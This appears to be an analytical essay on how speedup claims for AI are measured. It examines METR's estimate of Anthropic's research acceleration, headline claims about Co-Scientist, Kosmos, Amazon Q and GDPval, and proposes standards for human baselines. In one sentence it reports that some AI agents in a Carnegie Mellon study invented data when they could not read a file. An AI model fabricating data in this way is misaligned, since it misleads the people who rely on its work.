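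METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4x. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with various selections of models. A sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the data quite well. Drawing a single line through both the jump and the later progress gives a faster pace than treating the jump as a one-off gain.

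#### Whether the earlier period was unusually slow

An estimate of AI speedup that uses the past as its baseline includes any acceleration that would have happened without AI. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster on several measures around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic's increase may therefore be a late benefit of large-scale training for reasoning, not a result of AI helping its researchers.

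If this is right, METR's baseline covers a period when Anthropic was slow to adopt a method that others already used. This might also help explain why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier pace.

METR partly accepts this explanation for late 2025. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration then, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

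Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up their work.

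METR's judgement still deserves some weight, since its staff saw the evidence and disclosed the redactions. The published data alone are good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

#### What happened to the baseline in the news

Some reports changed the period of comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR's fast period had already begun by November 2025, a year before the assessment. METR compared that period with the 19 months before it, so its estimate does not show that the pace doubled between November 2025 and November 2026.

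Anthropic's policy uses a stricter baseline. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will consider progress dramatically accelerated when it reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's best earlier pace was 20% above its average for the 19 months, METR's 1.9x would be about 1.6x by that standard. Cotra still interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

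### Which of Anthropic's figures conflict

Most of the figures describe different things:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 8x | Merged code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 with the level before coding agents |
| 4x | Staff's own view of their output in March 2026 with and without AI |
| 2.8x, or about 2x after correcting for wordier code | Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift from coding agents alone |
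| 1.8x | The same uplift of 2.8x converted into overall R&D speed |
| 1.9x | METR's estimate of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with their earlier pace |

Research can move less than twice as fast even with eight times as much code, because code is only one part of research and some of the extra code is worth little. The 1.8x and 1.9x figures are close but do not confirm each other, because Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents in the spring, while METR measured acceleration from all causes over a full year.

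The April system card and METR's estimate could both be right if AI's contribution grew during the year. They seem to conflict because METR's fast period includes April. But Anthropic was describing only the acceleration due to AI, and METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

The harder disagreement is over how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. Kwa says 3.5x, while Cotra says about 4x to 9x at first and perhaps 10x after several months of faster progress.

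Cotra reasons that a model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, and that faster researchers improve only the algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, or two and a half times as fast if they account for two thirds. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that the required uplift is roughly the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. The higher figure of 10x allows for the easiest ideas running out sooner when research moves faster.

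This difference in method changes which of Anthropic's figures conflict:

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace by Greenblatt's formula | Overall pace by Cotra's reasoning, before ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.3x to 1.5x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.1x to 2.4x |

If the staff's 4x is a true researcher uplift, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI had more than doubled Anthropic's pace by March and that the system card must be wrong. Cotra's reasoning turns the same 4x into at most about 1.7x, which Anthropic could describe as short of doubling. The two methods use almost the same exponent (0.55 and 0.5), and most of the gap comes from Cotra counting growth in training compute as a separate source of progress that AI does not speed up.

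Cotra's method seems better suited to METR's estimate, because AECI scores reflect training compute as well as algorithms. But the conclusion that researchers are about ten times as fast depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, and METR redacted its reasons for believing that. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. Any such gain reduces the researcher uplift needed to explain the faster progress.

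Cotra also cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12x. This is close to 10x, but the reports are weak support for that figure because staff may be thinking of the work they now do. They would then be describing uplift on new tasks, which can be many times the gain in value. In the 40-hour example, a worker could truthfully report a 10x speedup on every task done with AI while the value of the week's work rose by only 1.4x.

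## Headline claims built on an assumed human time

The most striking speedups in public announcements often depend on a human time that nobody measured. Someone remembers how long a project took, guesses how long it would have taken, or assumes a time for each step. These are five prominent claims from 2024 and 2025:

| Claim | Source of the human time | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Co-Scientist solved in two days a problem that took biologists a decade | Length of a past project | 1,800x |
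| Edison Scientific's Kosmos does six months of research in a day | Users' estimates | 180x |
| Amazon's coding agent cut software upgrades from 50 developer-days to a few hours | An assumed time per step | 100x, if "a few hours" means four |
| GPT-5 does professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts | Experts' own reports | 90x |
| AI agents do office work 88% faster than people | Screen recordings | 8.5x |

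Researchers recorded people at work only for the smallest speedup. The jobs are too different for this to prove much, but the larger figures all have problems that researchers would have found by timing people.

### Experiments that the AI did not do

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent years investigating how pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They found that these pieces can use tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Before publishing this, Penadés asked the same question of Co-Scientist, a Google system that uses several language models to generate, criticize and rank hypotheses. Its top-ranked answer matched the team's. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* presented this as the system doing in two days what had taken the team a decade.

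The two periods cover different work. As the BBC article notes further down, the decade includes several years the scientists spent proving their answer. Co-Scientist proposed the answer but did no experiments.

A fairer calculation compares the project's actual length with how long it would have taken if the scientists had received the right hypothesis on the first day. If the project took T years and the proof took E of them, the speedup is about T/E, since the two days are negligible. For a ten-year project, that is 5x if the proof took two years and 2x if it took five. The scientists told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work, which fits a speedup of this size.

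Even this assumes that the team would have tested the right hypothesis first. Co-Scientist offered five, and Penadés thought all of them made sense. If each took two years to test and the right one came third, the project would have taken six years, a speedup of 1.7x. However, a speedup figure leaves out the benefit of one of the five, an idea the team had never considered and is now pursuing.

### Knowledge that people had to discover first

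The team chose a question it had already answered because the answer to a new one might take years to validate, Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. This was a sensible test of the system, but it meant that people had already found a question worth asking. Tiago Costa, who co-led the experiments, told Levey that scientists spend considerable time identifying the right questions and exploring dead ends.

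Co-Scientist also started with knowledge that the team lacked ten years earlier. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. The team had already shown in a 2023 paper that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to find that the DNA can use the tails of different viruses to reach new species.

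A human expert given the same material in 2025 would also have needed less than a decade. Co-Scientist would have been about 45 times as fast as a biologist from another laboratory who reached the hypothesis in three months, and seven times as fast as one who needed two weeks. Nobody ran this comparison, so there is no good estimate of how much faster the AI was at its part of the work.

The hypothesis was right. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* lists both the experimental paper and the paper on the AI test as published in Cell. The scientific papers make a narrower claim than the headline. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested whether the system could generate high-level hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*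 (Nature, May 2026) reports that the AI took two days to produce the finding.

The system's success on one question, chosen by its developers' partners, can't show how often it is right. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper". But she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge.

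### Waiting time counted as labour

How long a past project took is a poor measure of the labour it required, even when the AI does all the same work. Scientists wait for equipment, deliveries and reviewers, and they teach or work on other projects in the meantime.

This problem affects one of the arguments for Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and writing reports. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say that a run does the equivalent of six months' work by a PhD student or postdoctoral scientist. As partial support, they cite three findings that Kosmos reproduced, each of which had originally taken human scientists about four months.

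Rodriques and Hinks themselves ask what fraction of the scientists' time went to those findings. Four months of full-time work is about 700 hours, or 58 times as long as a 12-hour run. If the scientists spent a quarter of their working time on the project, the speedup falls to about 15x.

The original scientists may also have done work that Kosmos did not have to do. In one case, Kosmos received chemical measurements that another team had already taken from mouse brains. If the four months include any of that laboratory work, the comparison has the same fault as the Co-Scientist headline. A preprint of another of the three findings appeared before the training cut-off of Kosmos's underlying models, so the models could have learned from it, although Kosmos did not open it during the run.

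### Six months of research, or three weeks

The six-month figure comes from a poll. Edison ran Kosmos for seven users, showed them the results and asked how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), gives an average of 6.14 months with a standard deviation of 2.49. With only seven answers, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months, and it doesn't account for any error all seven users shared.

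Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and say the result shocked them. They therefore offer a second estimate of 4.1 months, based on what Kosmos did. In an average run, it read 1,500 papers and carried out 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, a person would need

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours

which is 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. Both of the times per step are assumptions. Rodriques and Hinks say that two hours is in line with METR's estimates of how long a software task current agents can do, but this is not evidence of how long a biologist needs for an analysis.

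Reading accounts for more than half of the 707 hours. A scientist would probably read far fewer than 1,500 papers in full and would drop many unpromising analyses early. Rodriques and Hinks say Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes", and the second estimate counts all of these as useful human work.

| Work a scientist would need to do | Human time | Speedup over a 12-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 papers and 166 four-hour analyses | 6.0 months | 87x |
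| 1,500 papers and 166 two-hour analyses | 4.1 months | 59x |
| 150 papers and 166 two-hour analyses | 2.1 months | 31x |
| 150 papers and 42 two-hour analyses | 0.7 months | 10x |

The last two rows use invented numbers of papers and analyses, but they show that a scientist who chose well might need only three weeks. The first row shows that six months is also possible if the analyses are difficult.

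The speedup also depends on how long Kosmos runs. Users' estimates of the equivalent human time roughly doubled between the fifth and twentieth cycles. If each cycle takes equally long, Kosmos did about half of the six months' work in the first quarter of the run, so stopping there would have about doubled the speedup.

Kosmos's 4.1 months are the sum of many short jobs. A system that can do 166 two-hour analyses, many of them in parallel, can produce months of work without being able to do a single task that takes a person months. Yet Rodriques and Hinks argue that Kosmos's results make METR's time horizons look too simple, since those were only a few hours at the time.

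The 12 hours also leave out the time the scientist spends preparing the data and checking the reports. Experts judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was highest for statements about data analysis, at 85.5%, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined results. Those interpretations are often what a scientist most wants from a report, and someone has to find the wrong ones. If preparation and checking take two working weeks, the scientist spends 80 hours instead of 707, a speedup of 8.8x in active human time.

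Edison often runs Kosmos several times on the same objective to explore different directions. This gives scientists more reports to read, and it means one run may not be enough to get the result.

The claim has sometimes been repeated without its caveats. Edison Scientific now says Kosmos completes six months of research in a single day, and FutureHouse, the non-profit that Edison grew out of, says much the same of its "AI Scientist". Both present this as fact, although it began as the average of seven estimates.

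### Upgrades that developers might not have done by hand

Amazon's claim is about much more routine work. In August 2024, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's coding agent, Amazon Q, had cut the average time to upgrade an application to a newer version of Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He estimated the total saving at 4,500 developer-years and called the number "crazy but, real", as quoted by Willison.

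For the estimate in AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, Amazon counted the dependencies it had migrated, meaning the outside software that each application relies on. But it assumed that a developer typically needs "a day or more" to migrate one by hand.

Amazon's figures are roughly consistent with each other. WorkLife (2024) reports that the company upgraded 30,000 applications. At 230 working days a year, a saving of 4,500 developer-years is about 35 days per application. AWS says many applications have dozens of dependencies. Jassy's figure of 50 days would give a saving of about 6,500 developer-years, so AWS has some reason to call its estimate conservative.

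A day per dependency could still be much too long on average. The same dependencies probably appear in many of Amazon's applications, and a developer who has migrated one before will usually be faster than a newcomer. If the average were two hours, the saving would be about 1,100 developer-years.

The time developers spent on the agent's work matters less. Jassy reported that developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews without further changes, and they presumably had to correct some of the rest. But even four hours of human work on each of the 30,000 upgrades would total only about 65 developer-years.

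A larger question is how much of this work Amazon would have done without AI. AWS describes the saving as 4,500 years of work "for over a thousand developers". A thousand developers would need four and a half years for that much work, but Jassy says Amazon upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Without AI, the company would have had to use many more developers, spread the work over years or leave much of it undone. Jassy describes such upgrades as work that developers dread or put off.

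AWS estimates that the upgrades save $260 million a year because the newer software runs more efficiently and needs fewer machines. If a developer-year costs $200,000, an invented but plausible figure, 4,500 developer-years would cost $900 million, which the savings would take about three and a half years to cover. At that cost, Amazon might have done the most valuable upgrades by hand and postponed the others.

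The figure of 4,500 developer-years is therefore better read as the amount of manual work the upgrades would have required than as labour Amazon would otherwise have paid for. Under other assumptions, that amount ranges from about 1,100 to 6,500 developer-years. Amazon also compared its agent only with manual upgrades, and upgrade scripts that use no AI might have been a stronger baseline.

### Quality that did not match

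The 100x speed figure for OpenAI's GDPval sets unreviewed drafts against experts' finished work. The experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked them, but nobody timed the work. Older models have even higher naive speedups than GPT-5:

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Naive speedup | Speedup with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x |
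| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x |

By the naive measure, the weakest model is the fastest. Counting review and redoing reverses the order, and GPT-4o then makes the expert slower.

The experts' reported times may also be too long. *Joules-to-GDP* collected new times for the same 220 tasks from experts working without AI. The median of the new times was 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's 5.00. The paper sometimes refers to the new times as estimates, so they may not be more reliable than the old ones, but the gap shows how uncertain the baseline is.

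The difference is large enough to turn GPT-5's gain into a loss. In the GDPval formula, trying the model first saves time only if

w × H > M + R

AI saves time overall only if the good drafts save the expert more time than drafting and review take. With GPT-5's figures, this requires the expert's time H to be at least 4.9 hours. The average expert time in *GDPval* is 6.7 hours, so GPT-5 comes out slightly ahead. If all the human times shrank in proportion to the new median, the naive speedup would fall from 90x to 42x, and the speedup with review from 1.12x to 0.83x. Experts who work faster might also review faster, which would make the loss smaller.

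#### Where the baseline understates the AI

OpenAI's researchers point out that their formula also disadvantages the model in several ways. For example, it includes the time to review the AI's work but not a professional's, although a supervisor would often review that too. If human work needs the same 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speedup rises from 1.12x to 1.20x.

Many of the drafts that the formula counts as failures were usable. When other experts reviewed drafts that had lost to human work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only that share of the losing drafts, GPT-5's speedup would be about 2.2x.

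The expert may also improve the prompt after a failed draft and get faster at reviewing with practice. However, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, and the time saved doesn't account for the harm of missing such a mistake. Depending on these choices, the same GPT-5 drafts give a speedup of about 0.8x to 2.2x, far below 90x.

### A speed claim that held up

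Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made a more careful comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). They hired three qualified people for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data or designing a logo, and recorded their screens. Four AI agents did the same tasks in 88.6% less time, making them 8.8 times as fast.

To test whether agents look fast because they fail and stop early, Wang and colleagues compared times only on tasks that both people and agents completed successfully. The agents still took 88.3% less time, a speedup of 8.5x, so quick failures explain almost none of the difference.

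The human times include some AI use, because people could use any tools they liked and about a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI. Using AI for particular steps made people 24.3% faster, while handing it the whole task made them 17.7% slower. Since most people didn't use AI and these effects partly cancel, the average human time without it would probably have been only about 3% longer.

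The paper also gives a range of "88.3–96.6% faster", but the 96.6% is a reduction in actions, not time. If it were a reduction in time, agents would be 29 times as fast. Agents took fewer actions partly because the recordings split human work more finely. Typing a short phrase could count as one human action, while an agent could write an entire file in one action.

The 8.5x figure applies only to work that succeeded, and the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. Some agents invented data when they couldn't read a file. Even if people had succeeded every time, the agents would have failed at about a third to a half of the work. If a person could spot every failure instantly and redid that work from scratch, the overall speedup would be between 1.6x and 2.3x.

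People can do better by giving agents only the parts of a task that agents do well. In one example, an agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone (a 3.2x speedup). The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones probably need less help of this kind.

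*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports speedups similar to the 8.5x figure. On tasks where the AI model GLM 5.2 matched the work of experts who had used AI, it took 83.7% less time than those experts (a 6.1x speedup) and 87.4% less than experts working without AI (7.9x). Two studies with different tasks and models thus suggest that AI was several times as fast as people on work it did well, not counting the time needed to check the result.

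The choice of baseline has a much larger effect on the average saving across all tasks, because experts who used AI also produced work that was harder to match. GLM 5.2 saved 1.64 hours per task compared with experts working alone, but only 0.58 hours compared with experts who used AI. *Joules-to-GDP* attributes slightly more than half of that drop to the higher quality of the assisted work and the rest to the shorter time it took.

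Neither saving accounts for the time spent on human review. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a draft for the same set of tasks, longer than the 1.64 hours (98 minutes) that GLM 5.2 saved. The comparison is rough because the two papers weight the tasks differently, but a full expert review of every draft could use up all the time saved.

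## What evaluators should measure and report

Readers could spot most of the problems in these speedup figures if evaluators described the people whose times they used as the baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) checked benchmark papers for a human baseline and found that 146 gave one and 305 did not. A test can rank AI models against each other without a human baseline, but evaluators need one to claim that AI is faster than people.

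### Existing rules for human comparisons

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between human and AI performance, even though developers often claim "super-human" results.

Wei and colleagues based their criteria on research about AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies whether a test measures what it is meant to measure (validity) and gives consistent results (reliability). A human time can be reliable without being valid. If ten contractors each took about 80 minutes to make a fix that takes a maintainer five, their times would be consistent but wouldn't show how much time an agent saves the maintainer. Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations for designing, running and reporting human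 baselines into a checklist, which they used for the review.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, include much of the same advice in a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They cite Wei and colleagues on several common faults: samples that are too small, human tests that evaluators shortened to save money, and claims such as "above human average" that leave out which humans. The standard has a minimum level and a level for full credit:

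| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and the reason for choosing those statistics |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time people actually spent |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Support for the reason, and the limits of the alternative |

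Ideally, evaluators would use a power calculation to decide how many people to test. It gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a certain size. Measuring human times can require a large sample. If times vary as much as they did among METR's baseliners, five successful attempts are enough to estimate a task's typical time to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 25% takes about 47 successful attempts.

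*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the standard with three AI company reports published before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three.

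Even that comparison has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. This can make a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly.

Official rules are less specific. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to telling the EU's AI Office how their models' scores compare with human baselines, "where applicable". The code calls for rigorous evaluations and lists large enough samples as one sign of rigour. But its glossary does not define a human baseline, so companies are largely free to choose which people their models are compared with.

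The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is joint guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It recommends choosing human or AI baselines to suit the evaluation's purpose and making them statistically robust. The guidance covers only automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government notice about similar draft guidance, says such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. For studies of human uplift, the network refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025).

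These rules mainly cover test scores. An evaluator could follow them all and still publish a misleading speedup, for example by leaving out the time people spend reviewing the AI's work.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

The right people to time depend on what someone will do with the result:

| Decision | People to test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to replace a contractor with an AI agent | Contractors new to the project | Time and cost per accepted piece of work |
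| Whether to give an expert team a new AI tool | Team members with their usual tools | The team's output with and without the new tool |
| Whether a model gives novices a dangerous ability | Novices with internet access but not the model | Share who succeed with and without the model |

For the first decision, the company should count failed attempts by both the contractor and the agent, since it may have to pay for them. It should also count the time its own staff spend checking either the contractor's or the agent's work.

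For the second, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together. The result is

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the quality of the work, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Evaluators would report the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and both together, f(K, L).

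Evaluators can also use these results to calculate a speedup. If an analyst takes 120 minutes to score 70 alone and 50 minutes to reach the same score with AI, the speedup is 2.4x. If the AI alone never scores above 60, it has no speedup at a score of 70, however fast it runs. For a team that already uses AI, the baseline should be its performance with its current tools.

The third decision needs a very different baseline. McCaslin and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI lets novices do dangerous things that previously required highly trained experts. Comparing the model with experts shows how much the model knows. Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below the experts' can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but novices start from a much lower level, so a model below that threshold could still help them.

 

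Suppose experts score 60% on a task, the model scores 50%, and novices score 15% alone but 45% with the model's help. The model scores below the experts but triples the novices' score. A model can also beat experts on a written test but be unable to help a novice with the laboratory work. Success rates are more useful than speedups for measuring help to novices, because a novice who never finishes has no completion time.

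### Why "conservative" can mean opposite things

A weak human baseline makes AI look better. This exaggerates the product in an advertisement, but in a risk assessment it errs towards caution by making the model look more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation may score too low, leading evaluators to overstate the risk.

METR's *safety security framework*, a template for AI developers, includes a risk threshold that an AI crosses if it can carry out cyberattacks like those of a nation state for about the same cost as human professionals, or less. Suppose an attack by AI costs $250,000. The AI is over the threshold if the evaluator thinks professionals would charge $400,000, but not if the evaluator thinks they would charge $100,000. Overestimating the human cost is the cautious error here because it makes the AI more likely to cross the threshold,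 but it would be misleading in a sales pitch for an AI security tester.

METR's practice of dropping failed human attempts lowers its estimates of AI time horizons. Lower estimates are conservative for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent at work, but not for someone who wants early warning of dangerous abilities.

In an uplift study, if only the control group is poorly motivated, the model's effect looks too large. If both groups are poorly motivated, few people in either may succeed, and a real effect could go unnoticed.

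Erring towards caution also has downsides, such as blocking biologists from a useful model. Evaluators should therefore publish their best estimate with a range, and say which end of the range they used for the decision and why.

### A reporting standard for speedup claims

A standard for speedups can take several items from McCaslin and colleagues, but it also needs items specific to time. The last column shows which items are which and gives the evidence for each inferred item.

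| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, qualifications and recruitment | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Context | How well they knew the project | Inferred from the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers |
| Source of the times | Share measured and share estimated, and who made the estimates | Inferred from the errors in estimated times |
| Failures | Number of failed attempts by people and AI, and how the calculation treats them | Inferred from the effect of success-only times |
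| Conditions | Tools, time limits and pay | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Human time with AI | Minutes spent on prompting, review and repair | Inferred from the effect of review on GDPval's speedups |
| Quality | The standard that both human and AI work had to meet | Inferred from the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge |
| Tasks | How the evaluator chose and weighted them, and whether people did them before AI | Inferred from task substitution |
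| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Choice of baseline | The speedup under at least two plausible baselines | Inferred from the size of the differences between baselines |

Some items need more detail than a table can hold. An evaluator who bans AI should explain how they enforced the ban. Liu and colleagues used screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and compared people's answers with AI-generated ones. They also paid $200 per finished task, whether it took one hour or five. This rewards speed, so readers need to know the payment terms to interpret the times.

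Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. That is a good default, but McCaslin and colleagues note that people may need a different interface for tests designed for models.

The two baselines should be alternatives that readers might really have, such as an employee and an outside contractor. Evaluators should choose them before seeing the AI's results. Otherwise a company could try ten baselines and publish the two that make its AI look best.

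#### An invented press claim, before and after

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent reviews supplier contracts 24 times faster than a lawyer. The agent takes five minutes per contract, and the company's product team estimates that a lawyer takes 120 minutes.

The company then runs a proper test on 12 contracts picked at random from those a client received last year. Eight outside lawyers make 24 attempts, two per contract, and 22 of their reviews meet the client's standard. Counting the time they spent on the two failures, they need 96 minutes per acceptable review. Three of the client's own lawyers, who know its usual terms, need 40 minutes per review and always meet the standard. A lawyer spends 15 minutes checking each of the agent's reviews and redoes 20% of them from scratch.

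| Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Original claim (120 ÷ 5) | 24x |
| Measured time for outside lawyers (96 ÷ 5) | 19x |
| With 15 minutes of checking (96 ÷ 20) | 4.8x |
| With 20% of reviews redone (96 ÷ 39.2) | 2.4x |
| The same for the client's own lawyers (40 ÷ 28) | 1.4x |

The revised announcement could read:

> Lawyers using our AI agent reviewed supplier contracts 1.4 times as fast as the client's own lawyers did without AI, and 2.4 times as fast as outside lawyers. We timed 11 lawyers on 12 contracts chosen at random from last year's. All the reviews met the same standard, and the times include checking the agent's work and redoing the 20% that failed.

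A linked page could give the lawyers' qualifications and pay, the time limit, the tools they used and the confidence intervals. The new claim is much less impressive, but a client can use it. A client with its own legal team should expect to save about 12 minutes per contract and can compare that saving with the agent's price.

The biggest correction in this example comes from checking time, which takes little effort to measure. The lawyers already use the agent, so the company only has to record how long they spend checking its work.

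### The cost of timing people

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours could cost more than $1 million, or $312 an hour, even if every attempt succeeds.

Human baselines are much cheaper for short tasks. At the $200 per task that Liu and colleagues paid, having 12 biologists do a task of up to five hours costs $2,400. A company that advertises a speedup on two-hour tasks can't fairly use the price of 32-hour baselines as an excuse.

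Evaluators can also save money by timing each task once, or timing only some of the tasks, as Vidgen and colleagues did to check their estimates. The rough calculation below uses METR's figures for how much individual times and expert estimates vary, and assumes that every attempt succeeds and comes from a different person.

| Plan for 50 tasks of 32 hours | Hours | Cost at $312 an hour | Likely error in the typical human time |
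|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at every task | 3,200 | $1,000,000 | Up to 1.2x |
| One attempt at every task | 1,600 | $500,000 | Up to 1.2x |
| One attempt at 20 tasks, corrected estimates for the rest | 640 | $200,000 | Up to 1.7x |
| Estimates only | 0 | Cost of the estimates | Up to 1.4x, plus any error the estimates share |

The second attempt at each task adds half a million dollars to the cost and hardly improves the accuracy of the overall figure, because random errors in different tasks mostly cancel out. It is more useful if the evaluator needs an accurate time for each task.

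The last row looks better than the third only if the estimates have no shared error, and nobody can know that without timing some of the work. If experts consistently guess three times too high, timing 20 tasks would very probably reveal it, but it could easily miss an error of 20%. That is good enough for a claim that AI is ten times as fast, but not for a claim of 1.2x.

#### Scarce experts and results that go out of date

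More funding can't always make a human baseline possible. Only a few people in the world may be able to do a task, and for work with dangerous substances it may be illegal or unsafe to have anyone try. McCaslin and colleagues accept cost, legal limits and safety as reasons to have no human baseline, as long as the evaluator explains them and offers another comparison. One option is to ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would worry them. Comparing a model only with other models is riskier, because each new model can seem only slightly more capable than the last while capabilities reach a dangerous level.

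Results also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI as rapidly surpassing expert baselines, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. By the end of a six-month trial, few people may therefore still use the model it tested.

AI results go out of date faster than measurements of how long people take without AI. Those human times change slowly, so evaluators can reuse them for many models. If a set of times costs $1 million to collect and is used for 20 models, the cost is $50,000 per model. The set can no longer be reused once AI can do nearly all the tasks or the answers have leaked into training data. Times for people who use AI go out of date much sooner.

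Sharing human data would spread the cost further. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardized task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions for uplift studies. A shared library of human times should contain every attempt, including failures, not just an average for each task. ErnestScribbler could test METR's treatment of failures only because METR had published data on individual attempts.

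Companies may object that their tasks or staff records are confidential. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive safety details to an independent third party, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. This would also work for confidential tasks and staff records.

#### Ranges when there is no money for timing

An evaluator who lacks the resources to time people on the task can still calculate the speedup for a range of human times. Varying the estimated time by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as in ErnestScribbler's test of METR's horizons, is a reasonable start. A naive speedup of 10x would become a range of 4.3x to 23x.

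The range also shows whether timing people is worth the money. A company that would buy an agent at a 4x speedup doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10x or 20x. For GPT-5's result on GDPval, however, the same factor turns the average expert time of 6.7 hours into a range of 2.9 to 15 hours. That range includes the break-even point of 4.9 hours, so the evaluator should pay to time people.
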